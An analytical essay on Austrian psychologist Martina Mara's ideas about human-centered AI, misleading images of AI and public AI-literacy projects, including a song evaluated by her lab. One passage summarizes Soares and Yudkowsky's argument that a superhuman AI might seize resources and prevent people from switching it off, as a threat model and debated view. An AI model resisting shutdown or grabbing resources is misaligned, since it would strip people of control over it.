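# Martina Mara on human-centered AI and public AI literacy

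## Who is Martina Mara, and what does Mara mean by human-centered AI?

Martina Mara is an Austrian psychologist who studies how people perceive and behave toward robots and artificial intelligence (AI), and how these technologies affect them. Since 2018 she has held a chair at Johannes Kepler University Linz (JKU), where she heads the Robopsychology Lab. In talks, newspaper columns and interviews she argues for human-centered AI, meaning AI designed around people's needs, abilities and wish for control rather than around what is technically possible. She also calls for AI literacy. She argues that everyone should know enough about what AI is, where it is used and where it fails to be able to use it sensibly and judge it critically.

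Mara worked in media before turning to psychology. Her CV at European Forum Alpbach, a yearly conference in the Austrian Alps, lists freelance print journalism in Vienna from 2004 to 2007 and a master's degree in communication science from the University of Vienna in 2008. From 2010 to 2014 she was a senior researcher at the Futurelab, the research arm of Ars Electronica, a Linz organization for art, technology and society that also runs a festival and a museum. The Futurelab exhibited humanoid robots. In *We Need Human-centered Robotics*, an interview for the German research foundation VolkswagenStiftung from about 2019, she recalled that many visitors recoiled from them in fear. Her 2014 doctorate from the University of Koblenz-Landau was on people's acceptance of human-like machines.

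Mara has written a technology column for the newspaper *Oberösterreichische Nachrichten* since 2016. JKU appointed her professor of robopsychology in April 2018, and by 2024 her title had become professor of the psychology of artificial intelligence and robotics. She also sat for many years on the Austrian Council for Robotics and Artificial Intelligence, a government advisory body. Ars Electronica listed her as a current member in about 2021, but a later profile accompanying Reisinger's *How Siri and Alexa bring back outdated gender stereotypes* describes her as a former member.

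### The basic terms

"Robopsychology" comes from the science fiction of Isaac Asimov, whose stories feature a psychologist for robots. Mara told the Austrian technology company Fronius in 2019 that her group had adopted the name but reversed its meaning, because the group is concerned with the well-being of people. Mara thinks robots have no psyche to study. In an interview with Reisinger from about 2019, she compared her field to occupational psychology, which isn't about the desk. Her group, the LIT Robopsychology Lab (LIT is the Linz Institute of Technology, part of JKU), mostly runs experiments because it favors studies that can test cause and effect. It uses qualitative and participatory methods mainly early on, while researchers are still forming hypotheses.

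One of its standing topics is anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits such as feelings or intentions to a machine, or designing a machine to invite this. A slight cue can prompt the attribution, as in Mara's example of a robot vacuum cleaner that happens to roll toward someone and seems to do so on purpose. People like human features in a robot up to a point, but many find a robot with silicone skin and artificial hair eerie, an effect researchers call the uncanny valley. Researchers disagree on the cause. Mara suggests that people may be unable to decide whether to classify the robot as human or machine, and so don't know what to expect of it.

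Trust in a system is a person's willingness to rely on it, which researchers measure by questionnaire or infer from behavior. It is easily confused with acceptance, which is the willingness to use the system or have it used. A clerk who has to use a program every day but rechecks each line of its output accepts the program without trusting it. Mayer and colleagues published a widely used psychological model of trust in 1995, which the Bayerische Akademie der Wissenschaften (2026) applies to AI. The model defines trust as a readiness to make oneself vulnerable to another party's actions, expecting that party to do what matters even when one cannot control it. Trust is therefore involved only when something is at stake, as Mara pointed out to Ars Electronica in about October 2022.

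Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is, so more trust is not always better. *The interaction between humans and robots*, an explainer from the Bavarian research institute bidt, describes workers who trust an industrial robot so much that they neglect safety precautions. Design that makes people more accepting of a robot can also make their trust less calibrated. Cute robots with round shapes and friendly eyes win sympathy, Mara said in the 2022 interview, and studies show that people also give them personal data more readily, even details related to their passwords.

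Explainable AI refers to methods for showing users why an AI system gave a particular output. The Worldwide Universities Network (2026) mentions visuals, interactive elements and personalized feedback, which are meant to help people see when to trust an answer and when to question it. Mara uses "explainable" more broadly, to include a robot arm that signals which object it will reach for next, even though this signals a coming action rather than explaining a past one.

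### The argument, step by step

When Ars Electronica asked Mara in about mid-2021 what robots would mean for the future of work, she said the question should be reversed. Because people develop robots and AI, which "don't just fall from the sky", they should first ask what they want work to look like and how they want robots to change their lives. About two years earlier, she had told VolkswagenStiftung that people produce the data an algorithm learns from and set its goals, so we should fear how individuals use the system, or the false assumptions they feed into it, not the system itself.

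This is a good argument against fatalism. It is a weaker argument that the people who will work beside a robot have any say in the matter, because they are rarely the ones who build it. Mara recognizes this problem and, in the same 2021 answer, asks for a broader and more democratic debate.

In that debate, Mara herself proposes that machines should complement people rather than copy them or compete with them. This was already the central idea of a talk in November 2018, when Mara (2018), in *The demystification of the robot*, contrasted complementary relationships between humans and machines with the fear of substitution. One reason is psychological. A machine in human shape suggests that it could replace the whole person, and she thinks media images reinforce this impression. The other reason is that people and robots are good at different things. Robots, as she described them in 2021,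 can do the same work around the clock without tiring, but they need clearly structured tasks and are poor at applying what they have learned in a new context. People can do that, and they tend to dislike the repetitive, monotonous or dangerous work that suits robots very well, a pairing Mara called "a wonderful match".

Her most concrete example is the care of elderly people. In the VolkswagenStiftung interview, she divided the job into tasks. Caregivers still lift patients, but because lifting ruins their backs, they wear an exoskeleton, a supporting frame that takes some of the strain. A transport robot can move laundry, since that requires no contact with patients. The staff still talk to patients and show understanding, and now have more time to do so. Her plan does not include an affectionate android that caresses patients.

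The plan works only if the employer cooperates. A nursing home can spend the hours it saves on conversation, or it can cut staff. Sorting tasks by who does them best can also take the interesting ones away from the worker, and bidt warns against making the worker a mere "gap filler" for the robot. The philosopher of technology Mark Coeckelbergh raised a similar doubt in a joint interview with Mara in January 2023, Jungnikl-Gossy's *Hat künstliche Intelligenz mehr Hirn als unser Hausverstand?* (roughly, "Does artificial intelligence have more brains than our common sense?"). His example was email, which was supposed to lighten office work but ended up swamping people. Mara agreed, saying that because writing has become easier, people now get a hundred messages a day where they might have had five letters.

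People who share a task with a machine also have to be able to follow what it is doing. Mara told VolkswagenStiftung that engineers had concentrated on getting robots to read humans. She wanted humans to be able to read robots too, since not knowing what is about to happen makes people uncomfortable. She also told Fronius that a worker should feel safe and not too dominated. Some people will get on better with a robot that takes the initiative, others with one that mostly waits for commands, and novices and experts have different needs. By September 2021, in *Un-Magic the Machine! On the Need for AI Literacy and Understandable Robots*, she had listed three things she wanted users to understand about a system: its purpose, how it makes decisions and what it will do next (Mara, 2021).

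A person can follow what a machine is doing without being able to control it. A worker who sees a robot arm heading for the wrong part, for example, still needs a way to stop it. Mara's later statements come closer to addressing control, because they treat autonomy, the ability to decide about one's own actions, as a need that AI design has to protect.

The last step concerns who takes part in design. Mara complained to Reisinger that developers often build a gadget first and only at the end have psychologists or social scientists look at how people will cope with it. In lectures she liked to show a soap dispenser whose sensor responded to a white hand but gave Black people no soap. In the October 2022 interview, she proposed bringing people of different ages, genders and backgrounds into research and design early. Her current project ExplAIn Together, which the Austrian Science Fund FWF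 is supporting from March 2026 to February 2028, does this through citizen science, research in which members of the public help to set questions, gather data or interpret results. About ten people aged 18 to 25 and ten aged 60 or over will work with the researchers on what users believe about how AI works and what they need explained. The participants will have influence over the study, but not over what chatbot companies decide to sell.

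### From robots to chatbots

In 2018 and 2019 Mara talked mostly about physical machines. She told Fronius that most people had hardly any experience with physical robots beyond vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers, and that this would probably change over the next ten to twenty years. She expected driverless cars within five years. She already cited voice assistants such as Alexa as examples, but her worry about machines imitating humans was mostly about their appearance.

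In an interview with Jungnikl-Gossy published just after the release of ChatGPT, Mara derived human-centeredness from three basic psychological needs: autonomy, competence and social relationships. Algorithms affect autonomy by suggesting more and more of people's everyday decisions. They affect the sense of competence when, for instance, software analyzes an X-ray faster than a doctor. They affect relationships through applications that talk like a friend but treat everything the person says as data and mirror it back. Mara still saw a good use for a social robot in a lonely grandmother's home, to put her in touch with other people.

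Mara (2024) still focused on industrial work in *The Future is Cognitive*, a May talk about workers who share their jobs with collaborative robots and with AI that analyzes data. She repeated the earlier demand that a robot arm show where it is heading, and added that an AI system should state how reliable its result is. Since then her public talks have moved further toward chatbots. Johannes Kepler University Linz lists one from October 2025 on the risks and side effects of chatbots' simulated humanity, and one from February 2026 on the humanization of AI and trust in information. Her warning against copying people is the same as in 2018, but it now concerns how chatbots converse rather than how robots look.

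Part of the change in Mara's thinking came before ChatGPT. Around 2019 she described her work as finding out how robots and AI "need to be shaped so that we accept them". By October 2022, shortly before the chatbot appeared, she was calling designing for acceptance "often too simplistic a goal" and wanted to know how to counteract unjustified trust.

### Does the complementarity claim hold up?

AI now does much expert work on its own. If the division of labor is based on what machines cannot do, it has to change each time they learn to do something new, and the human share shrinks. In August 2026 the Austrian public radio station Ö1 broadcast a discussion with Mara, recorded in November 2025. In its announcement, *Generation Z zwischen Robotern und KI* (2026), the station wrote that jobs are disappearing within a few years because AI performs them, while new ones arise. This is the station's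 claim, not Mara's, and it comes without figures, so it is weak evidence about the labor market.

Mara's own interviews illustrate the problem better. In about 2019 she called the combination of a physician's experience and AI data analysis "unbeatable" for reading X-rays. In January 2023 she used X-rays as an example of a skill in which the machine is faster, and she treated how the two should complement each other as an open question. In 2021 she expected people to remain superior "for a very long time" at applying what they know to other areas. She was speaking of robots, but she drew a conclusion about work in general, and for much desk work the forecast has failed. According to FWF's description of her current project, people use chatbots for factual information, ideas, writing, and personal thoughts and feelings, a range that goes well beyond clearly structured tasks. People are confiding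 in chatbots even though communicating and showing understanding was the one thing she had said humans would "always" do better. This does not prove that chatbots understand them, and FWF warns that people confide in them whether or not the system is suited to giving reliable answers.

The objection weakens Mara's reason for expecting the division of tasks to turn out well for people, but she never promised that every job would survive. She said in 2021 that it would be naïve to assume so, and in 2023 that certain occupations will be replaced. The claim that the robots' job would never be to replace humans completely came from Roland Haring, a director of the Futurelab, in the 2021 interview.

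A defender could reply that complementarity is a claim about what people should choose to build, and that no gain in capability can refute such a claim. Mara does not answer the objection this way in the interviews, but the reply can be reconstructed from her insistence in 2021 on asking first what future people want, and from the three needs she discussed in 2023. If doctors need to exercise their competence, a hospital has a reason to choose diagnostic software that keeps them reasoning about the image, even where the software alone would be quicker.

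The reply works, but it means the position now requires a sacrifice. In the 2021 version nobody had to give anything up, because robots took the work that people disliked and did it well. Once machines are also good at the work people enjoy, reserving some of it for people may mean slower or costlier results. In medicine it may mean worse results, such as a missed tumor, which matters more to the patient than the radiologist's sense of competence. Someone has to decide in each field how much performance to give up for the sake of good work, and Mara's interviews contain no rule for deciding this. Many employers may not feel free to choose if their competitors automate. Haring thought in 2021 that cost would protect human labor for a very long time because robots capable of complex tasks were so expensive to build, but that does not protect jobs from software that costs little to copy.

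Other parts of her case get stronger as machines improve. The more a system can do, the more it matters that users can follow and overrule it, and that it is not presented as a friend. In the 2021 interview, she wanted schools to promote "characteristically human" skills such as creativity, critical thinking and social communication, because she expected them to become more relevant. That forecast is open to the same objection as the division of tasks. Her wish for everyone to have a basic knowledge of how the technology works is not, because it doesn't depend on which tasks machines can currently do.

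## Why does Mara think the public gets a false picture of AI?

In calling for AI literacy, Mara assumes that many people misunderstand what AI is, and she blames pictures for much of this. AI has no body, so people who need to illustrate it often use a humanoid robot or a glowing brain. In her view, a machine in human shape looks like a rival that could take over everything a person does. She thinks people then fear the wrong thing and overlook the AI they already use every day. Mara made these points separately, mostly in interviews between 2019 and 2023. She has her own data on what the pictures show, but not on the other points.

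### What picture libraries offer

Ars Electronica's *Faces of AI* (2021), the text for an installation by Mara's lab, starts from the problem that AI has "no body, no face" while the hype around it "demands images". In the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?*, an article on Oxford researcher Maggie Mustaklem's work, the journalist admits to having used pictures of eerie robots and lines of code on a blue background because AI is hard to depict without resorting to photos of screens.

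The lab collected stock images, which agencies license to media and companies, under the keyword "Artificial Intelligence" and drew a random sample of 450. 118 students in JKU's master's program in AI sorted these by motif, such as robot, brain, network or user. They also rated how beautiful and how creepy they found each image, how human-like the AI in it looked, and how realistic the depiction was in their expert view.

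Sources differ on the collection's size. Ars Electronica and Mara give 10,000 images, while JKU Linz's *Faces of AI* (2021) gives 20,000 thumbnails from the agencies Getty Images and Alamy. The difference hardly affects the results, because the ratings cover only the 450 images, and a random sample of that size puts any percentage within about five points of the true figure for either total.

Mara told Jungnikl-Gossy the main result in January 2023. Human-like depictions of AI and depictions with a threatening aspect were the most common, and people doing something with AI appeared much less often. She gave no percentages, so her statement shows the ranking but not the size of the differences. The lab has since published a four-page article on the subject for professional readers, *Faces of AI* (Mara, Meloni and Meyer, 2026), in the magazine *Interactions*.

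AI students are a sensible choice for judging realism but a poor stand-in for the public on creepiness, since people who train neural networks may be less unsettled by a robot face than other people are.

At the 2021 festival, the lab presented the ratings as part of the exhibition Demystify AI. Visitors looked at walls of screens through one of four "eyes" with polarizing filters. Each eye revealed only the images that the students had rated as especially beautiful, creepy, human-like or realistic. The lab left visitors to consider what the images had in common and what other pictures of AI might look like.

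The supply of images has probably not become more varied since then. AIhub's *Images of AI between fiction and function* (2025) describes a loop in which AI-generated stock images repeat the dominant style and crowd out alternatives. When someone asked ChatGPT in January 2025 for an image of "Artificial Intelligence", it produced a humanoid with a glowing, transparent brain. This is only one output, but it closely resembles the images in the 2021 collection.

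### What newspapers print

Editors don't have to choose the kinds of images that are most common in image libraries. For *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues (2025) examined 818 images from 589 articles about AI in six German national newspapers and magazines, comparing 2019 with the twelve months from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Three coders recorded every object in each image, so a picture of a woman beside a robot counted in both categories.

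| Share of all objects in the images | 2019 | 2022/23 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 44% | 45% |
| Robots | 16% | 7% |
| Computers | 9% | 13% |

Robot pictures were also rare in articles on generative AI, such as ChatGPT, where critics most expect them to be misused. Only about 8% of these articles had one.

This result is compatible with Mara's because the two teams measured different things. A library search returns only pictures tagged "artificial intelligence" and counts each of them once, even if nobody bought it. A newspaper reporting on the founder of an AI company prints a portrait of the founder, which is unlikely to have that tag. Stock images are most useful when an article offers no person or event to photograph. The German data fit this explanation, since editors often used robots to symbolize AI in general when an article wasn't about a particular system. They did so less often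 in the later period.

The people pictured in the German newspapers were mostly the protagonists of the articles, among them scientists, managers and artists, whereas Mara wants to see people using AI. Readers learn no more about the technology from a portrait of a manager than from a picture of a robot, but the portrait does at least remind them that people decide what AI is for. Critics whom Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues cite complain that robot pictures hide this.

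Some of the study's numbers support Mara's view. Of the robots pictured, 80% were humanoid in 2019 and 97% in the second period. Robots made up a smaller share of AI images in the second period, but their number rose from about 35 to 67 because the six newspapers printed more than four times as many AI images.

Earlier research gives mixed evidence on whether robots dominate news images of AI. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues report that Kong's 2019 analysis found humans in 72% of the AI images in the *New York Times* and 85% of those in *China Daily*, but that pictures of AI itself typically showed a humanoid robot. Zhai and colleagues, who sorted news images automatically, found that robots were the most common type and became more common from 2015 to 2019, though Leidecker-Sandmann's team thought the quality of that data was hard to judge. The team's own results cover six quality titles,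 so they don't show how tabloids, television or company websites depict AI.

So it is more accurate to say that a humanoid robot is the standard choice when someone wants a picture of AI in general than to say that the media show AI as a humanoid robot.

### From the picture to the fear

In Fronius' *Professor Mara, you call yourself a robopsychologist* (2019), Mara said that media attention to humanoids often gave a misleading picture and created "false anxiety". Around the same time, she told VolkswagenStiftung that human-like robots prompt more fear of being replaced than mechanical-looking machines or virtual bots do. She called the idea that a machine could replace a whole person "pure mythology" because AI could not do many things people can, though that reason has weakened since.

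Mara has stronger evidence that people are afraid than evidence of why. She cited a European Commission survey in which 27,000 respondents were happiest to see robots used in space research, and noted that acceptance is often very low in child care and elderly care. But a parent can object to leaving a toddler with a machine without being influenced by science fiction.

In 2021 the lab itself noted how little research existed on how media images of AI affect audiences. General research on news gives some support to the idea that they do. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues report from earlier work that readers often follow the picture when it conflicts with the text. Their own data make a simple link between robots and fear less likely, at least in what German newspapers print. Between the two periods, the share of images presented in connection with risks rose from 26% to 39%, while the share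 showing robots more than halved.

None of this measures what readers felt. A direct test would randomly assign people to see the same article with a picture of a humanoid robot, a screenshot or no picture, then ask what they fear and what they think the system can do.

Mara discussed these effects with the Greek artist Kyriaki Goni at the 2021 festival, on a panel about AI and media literacy titled "A Communication Problem?". The panel covered typical media narratives and their impact, responsible communication and ways to increase public AI literacy, according to Ars Electronica's *AI x Media Literacy* (2021). If the problem were only one of communication, better pictures would help a lot, and the London organization Better Images of AI already commissions free ones. But making them available may not be enough, because editors may care more about an image's composition or emotional force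 than its accuracy, a possibility Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues also raise.

Mara also thinks the popular image of robots distracts people from how AI is actually used. Most people, she told Jungnikl-Gossy, imagine AI as a magical humanoid walking through the streets, when it is really invisible and at work in weather forecasts and translation systems. She is constantly asked when the Terminator or the sex robot will arrive, but she would rather talk about training data. She gave VolkswagenStiftung the example of recruiting software that learns from past hiring and screens out women who apply as engineers. Amazon had just had to abandon such a system. Mark Coeckelbergh, the philosopher interviewed alongside her in 2023, suggested that such uses get so little attention because they don't make impressive photos. People who use AI to influence an election, for example, are just people sitting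 in an office.

Mara offered no survey of what most people imagine, and chatbots have since changed the situation. People who type a question into ChatGPT know that they are using AI. In the later German sample, ChatGPT was already tied with computer chips as the most frequently pictured computer motif. Her point now applies mainly to systems that work out of sight, such as those that rank job applicants or set prices.

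A false picture can also make people expect too much of AI. According to the project description for JKU Linz's *Demystify AI!*, myths about AI cause false expectations as well as diffuse fears. In 2024 Mara applied this to factories, where users with little technical expertise often have mystified ideas about the machines they work with. A worker who thinks a robot has human common sense may expect it to notice a hand in the way.

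### Chatbots that play the human

With chatbots, the misleading impression comes from the product itself. Two of Mara's recent public talks listed by Johannes Kepler University Linz were about this. The title of the October 2025 talk begins "Is somebody speaking here?" and then mentions the risks of "simulated humanity". The February 2026 talk, "Machines that seem like us", linked the subject to trust in information.

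Other work suggests how a human manner could affect trust in information, which the titles do not explain. Research since the 1990s, which the University of Würzburg's *CHAT* project builds on, has found that people respond to technologies much as they do to other people, even though they know they are dealing with machines. In conversation, people judge a statement partly by the speaker. A pharmacist has training and could lose their license over a wrong answer, so their calm explanation that two medicines are safe together is some evidence that they are. A chatbot can produce the same calm tone whether its answer is correct or invented. A user who responds to the tone out of habit will trust both answers equally, so their trust is no longer calibrated.

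If the Würzburg account is right, knowing that an AI is a machine may not be enough to protect users. AI's human manner is also deliberate. In *Considerations on AI-imitations of Humans from an Ethical Perspective*, Heesen (2026) lists messenger assistants, teaching agents, clones of living and dead people, and artificial romantic partners, and sees them all as attempts to make users believe that they are having a human-like conversation.

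This is in some tension with Mara's earlier work on the uncanny valley, in which human likeness put people off. Both findings can hold if androids put people off because their almost-human bodies keep revealing that they are machines. A text chatbot has no body, so it can sound human without that mismatch. Still, some users may find an overly friendly chatbot manipulative and trust it less. Experiments are needed to determine how large the effect is and how its direction varies between users.

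### Consciousness and catastrophe

Mara told VolkswagenStiftung in about 2019 that robots have no consciousness, and that no prototype anywhere suggested it would be possible in the foreseeable future. She didn't say what would count as a sign that it was possible. In 2023 she described the AI of the time as a statistical tool that learns from data and makes forecasts. The phrase "simulated humanity" in her 2025 title refers to how chatbots come across to users and doesn't imply a theory of machine consciousness.

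The VolkswagenStiftung interviewer also asked Mara about Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could one day wipe out humanity. She described an "absurd back and forth" between people like Hawking, who predict dystopia, and people like Mark Zuckerberg, who believe AI will solve all of mankind's problems. She advised being wary of such extreme predictions and repeated her argument that people set a system's goals.

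Being wary of extremes is reasonable advice, but it doesn't show that Hawking is wrong. An extreme prediction can be true even if someone else predicts the opposite. The claim that people set the goals is a real argument, but today's most worried researchers reject it.

Nate Soares is one of them. acTVism's *Forscher warnt „Übermenschliche KI würde uns alle töten“* (2025) is a German transcript of an interview about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They argue that developers grow modern AI through training instead of writing its behavior line by line, so they can't be sure what goals it ends up with. In their view, a system far more capable than people, with goals even somewhat different from theirs, would have reason to take the resources people depend on and to stop anyone from switching it off.

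This argument doesn't depend on humanoid robots. The system Soares fears could run in a data center and have no face, so Mara's image study isn't evidence against the argument. The danger could be real even if the frightening pictures of it are unrealistic. Many people may well have picked up their fear from films and stock images, as Mara thinks, but they could still be right for reasons they have never heard. The robot pictures may even hurt Soares's case by making a serious argument look like a film plot.

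Soares's conclusion is also far from settled. It depends on how training shapes a system's goals and whether developers could detect and correct a bad result in time, and researchers disagree about both. But anyone replying to Hawking would have to take a position on these questions.

Mara gave her answer years before ChatGPT was released. In 2023 she still objected to frightening visions of the future, but said that AI carries "realistic risks" as well as realistic opportunities. No later public statement by her on superintelligence or AI catastrophe has been found, so her current view on either is unknown.

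## How does Mara try to teach the public about AI?

Mara argues for AI literacy partly on democratic grounds. In representative surveys, most Austrians say they know hardly anything about AI, although the media report on it daily. This is especially visible among women and older people, according to JKU's description of Songs about AI, one of the lab's projects. The lab argues that if more people understood the basics, more of them could have a say in how AI shapes the future. It also thinks the usual formats don't reach people who are less comfortable with technology, so it has spent several years trying others, including games, exhibitions and songs.

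The surveys record how much people say they know, so part of the gap between women and men may be a difference in confidence. A woman who answers "hardly anything" may know as much as a man who answers "quite a lot", and if so, encouragement might help her more than a lesson would.

The link between understanding AI and having a say in it is also weaker than it looks. Citizens can vote on a nuclear power station without knowing physics, and someone who fully understands how recruiting software learns still can't stop an employer from buying it. But a more modest version of the argument seems right, because an applicant who knows that such software can repeat past discrimination knows to ask whether the company used it.

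### Exhibitions that double as experiments

Mara and her colleague Nives Meloni led Demystify AI, the lab's 2021 festival exhibition, in JKU's Learning Center. Its stated purpose, according to Ars Electronica's *Psychology*, was to make public discussion of AI more democratic, realistic and critical. Besides the stock-image installation Faces of AI, the exhibition included two games based on the lab's research. In AI Forest, players hunt for mushrooms with an identification app. In Serum 13, a virtual-reality "trust game", they solve puzzles in a virtual medical laboratory with a voice assistant available as a partner (Ars Electronica, 2021).

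A player of Serum 13 has to decide whether to rely on the assistant, much as a driver does with a navigation system. This is a good way to make people notice that trusting a machine is a decision. But it teaches calibrated trust only if players also find out when the advice was good. Otherwise, a player who trusts a bad assistant and gets lucky learns the wrong lesson.

Since 2022 the lab has curated the changing works in "Me and the Machines" at the Ars Electronica Center in Linz, where visitors can explore how they respond to robots and AI and take part in studies on the spot. In Contact, one of the first works, they could interact with an industrial robot arm that the artists Emanuel Gollob and Magdalena May had fitted with a new tool. The arm looks nothing like a person, and visitors were to ask themselves whether they still saw it as a social counterpart. Mara told Ars Electronica that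 the museum gives her research a very broad audience, from schoolchildren and senior citizens to artists and technology experts.

The museum's visitors are a wider range of people than a university lab usually gets, but they have all chosen to visit a museum about technology. Mara's newspaper columns could reach people who opened the paper to read about something else.

Teaching and research can also conflict. The lab gives different visitors to the mushroom game different versions of the AI to find out what trust depends on. That is sensible research design, but some visitors may get a less instructive version.

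### From a hundred questions to one song

In the project "How to Explain AI", which ran from 2022 to 2024, the lab let other people decide what needed explaining. The Ludwig Boltzmann Gesellschaft, an Austrian research organization, funded it. Twenty people from outside the lab took part as "co-researchers", and Ludwig Boltzmann Gesellschaft's *How to Explain AI* promised them financial compensation.

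Meyer, Meneweger and colleagues (2023), in *How to explain AI in an understandable way?*, describe the procedure. They divided the co-researchers into three groups:

- Ten citizen scientists aged 18 to 62, with no expert knowledge of AI, collected around 100 questions they wanted someone to answer.
- Six artists, working in fields from pottery to theater and media art, came up with ways to present the answers.
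- Four people who work in AI checked facts and pointed out topics the others had missed.

The groups met separately, three times each, for about three hours per meeting, and the researchers carried results from one group to the next. Between meetings, the citizen scientists also observed their everyday encounters with AI. The experts then answered the questions these participants had brought, instead of opening with a lecture. According to Meyer and colleagues, the experts found it rewarding to answer seemingly trivial questions in plain words.

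Four citizen scientists, three artists, two AI experts and three of the researchers then met for half a day and came up with ideas for conveying the basics of AI through art. The project developed three of these further: a circus show, a sticker campaign and a song. The song won, though Meyer and colleagues don't explain why.

The procedure gave laypeople real influence over the questions but less over the answer, since only four of the ten attended the joint workshop. The group was also a poor match for the people the lab most wants to reach. All ten were already interested in the topic and the oldest was 62, so the project revealed little about what puzzles retired people in their seventies who have been avoiding the subject.

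The singer-songwriter Blonder Engel ("blond angel") wrote the song's words and music between April and July 2023, drawing on the workshop findings and several conversations with the lab. He is a comic performer who appears in golden leggings and angel wings. The title, "A Liadl, ans üwa KI", is Upper Austrian dialect for roughly "a little song, one about AI". The lab chose dialect to reach people who would never read a technical publication in English.

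In *A song all about AI*, the English version, Blonder Engel first defines AI as a technology that people design and apply. It learns from the data people give it, and it analyzes and predicts. He then describes its limits: it beats you at chess but not at tennis, and it writes texts it doesn't understand. His examples of AI that people may not notice include film recommendations that miss your taste and a navigation system that sends you into the woods. He also says that AI adopts human mistakes, briefly mentions fake news and servers, and declines to take a side for or against AI. The refrain is that in the end "you and I" decide.

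In a few minutes of comedy, the song covers a lot of what the lab means by AI literacy. The lesson that a system learns from human data and can pick up human errors will stay useful, but the jokes about incompetence date quickly. A listener who remembers AI mainly for getting directions wrong may trust it too little once it gets them right. The song also presents the question of whether a chatbot understands what it writes as settled, in half a line, although the answer is disputed.

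The refrain repeats Mara's argument against fatalism and has the same weakness, since most listeners will never build an AI system.

Mara hosted the first presentation on October 12, 2023, at the Kepler Salon, a venue for public talks in Linz. Blonder Engel performed, and project participants discussed AI literacy, according to LIT Robopsychology Lab's *A Song All About AI*. The lyrics are free to download in dialect, standard German and English, and JKU suggested using them to start discussions in school classes and workshops. In May 2024 the lab took the song to a pop-up store on Linz's main square for eleven days, with live music, workshops and talks. Passers-by there are probably closer to the intended audience than festival visitors.

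### Did the song teach anyone anything?

Shortly before the song's release, the LIT Robopsychology Lab tested it in *A Comparison Study*. The lab randomly assigned 97 people to hear either the song or a spoken version with the same content and length. Everyone heard their recording twice, first with subtitles and then without. They then rated how entertaining and informative it was, as well as their own awareness of AI and competence with it. About two weeks later, 81 of them filled in a second questionnaire.

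Because the two groups were randomly assigned and got the same information, a clear difference between their ratings most likely comes from the music. Mara announced the results through JKU in October 2023. Listeners found the song just as informative as the spoken version and much more entertaining, and they were seven times as likely to listen to it again. She also said that repeated engagement with the content had improved listeners' AI literacy over time.

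The sevenfold figure is hard to interpret because the announcement gives no average ratings, percentages or margins of error. It could mean 70% of one group against 10% of the other, or 7% against 1%. It presumably reflects what people said they would do, since the song came out only after the second questionnaire, too late for the figure to measure what they did at home.

"Just as informative" also needs some caution. If the two groups were about equal in size, each had around 48 people. A study that small has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.57 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. (The standard deviation measures how widely individual ratings spread.) So the music could have made the content somewhat easier or harder to take in without the lab noticing.

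The claim about AI literacy is the weakest. According to the lab's description, participants first filled out the questionnaire after listening, so there was no earlier score for comparison, and every group heard a recording. If self-ratings rose over the following two weeks, the recordings may have been the cause, but the questionnaire may also have prompted people to notice AI around them, and the news in September 2023 was full of ChatGPT. Sixteen people also dropped out, perhaps the least interested ones.

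Even a better-designed comparison would have been limited by its reliance on self-ratings. A catchy song can make people feel they understand a subject when they couldn't answer a simple question about it. Self-ratings can also fall when people learn something. Someone who learns from the song that AI is hidden in half the apps on their phone may realize how little they had noticed and rate themselves lower than before, which the questionnaire would record as a loss.

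To show that people learned something, the lab would need to ask them questions with right and wrong answers before and after. It could ask why a recruiting program might favor men, or which of five household devices use AI. A project at the University of Würzburg produced AICOS, a tool meant to measure AI competence objectively. It also produced MAILS, a questionnaire in which people rate their own AI competence, as Carolin Wienrich explained to the German science news service idw.

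Larger studies have looked at learning more directly. Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled study with 605 participants on how interactive tutorials affect the learning of particular concepts, such as fairness and bias in language models. Ulm University's *Building AI competences through experience-based and tool-based learning* describes a randomized field experiment with 1,346 pupils in the German state of Baden-Württemberg. Some classes used an interactive tool to train an image classifier, and others had a lesson without it. Both groups knew more about AI afterwards. So people can learn the basics in a 90-minute lesson, but it remains open whether they can learn them from a song.

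The lab's results still give some support to using music, because the lab wanted to reach people who ignore the usual formats. If two explanations are equally informative, the one people want to hear again is more useful. But the lab ran the test at the Kepler Salon, the Ars Electronica Center and a university innovation center, and people who go to such places are probably already interested in technology. The lab would learn more from a test in a pub or a seniors' club.

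The project's later claims go further than its announced results. The abstract of its impact report, *How to explain AI* (2025), is still fairly careful, stating that the co-researchers reported more interest in AI and that the public had the opportunity to engage with the topic. By November 2025, JKU's description of a talk in Turkey, *Fostering AI Literacy through Participation and Creative Interventions* (2025), stated that follow-up studies and field experience had shown that such formats can help reduce anxieties and foster inclusion. According to the lab's description, the song experiment measured neither anxiety nor inclusion.

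### Rap, rants and an award

The lab still commissioned more music, adding two pieces in 2024 with support from the state of Upper Austria. These covered narrower subjects than "what is AI?". The lab presented all three pieces on September 6 at that year's Ars Electronica Festival, in a 90-minute show that Mara moderated.

The rappers Yasmo and Flip contributed "Hi, AI (134 TWh)", about the climate impact of AI. According to the LIT Robopsychology Lab's *News & Events*, the number comes from a scientific forecast that AI systems worldwide would soon need up to 134 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. About 15 one-gigawatt power stations running around the clock would produce that much. The title leaves out "up to", so a listener could easily mistake the upper end of a forecast for a measurement.

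The other new piece was a set of Gstanzl, which Ars Electronica describes as an old form of sung rant. The writer Dominika Meindl and Mara wrote them about gender inequality in AI and sang "against a patriarchal AI" with the labor researcher Sabine Köszegi and others. The subject fits the lab's concern about who is left out. Women who hear mostly men talk about AI may well conclude that it isn't for them, and a funny song by women could help change that even if it has no technical content.

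The event included talks as well as songs. According to the program in LIT Robopsychology Lab's *G’sungen, g’rappt & g’stanzlt* (2024), the computer scientist Ivona Brandic spoke about energy use and Köszegi about gender inequality in the AI sector. Ulrike Domany-Funtan, from an association for digital skills, covered what Austrians know about AI, and Kathrin Meyer presented the lab's research on music. This seems better than playing the songs alone, because the music attracts an audience and the speakers can add qualifications, such as "up to", that the songs leave out.

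In 2025 Meyer, Mara and three colleagues received the JKU Kepler Award in Science Communications, in the category for outreach to the general public. The prize is the university's own and is not evidence of what audiences learned.

### New projects and a revised law

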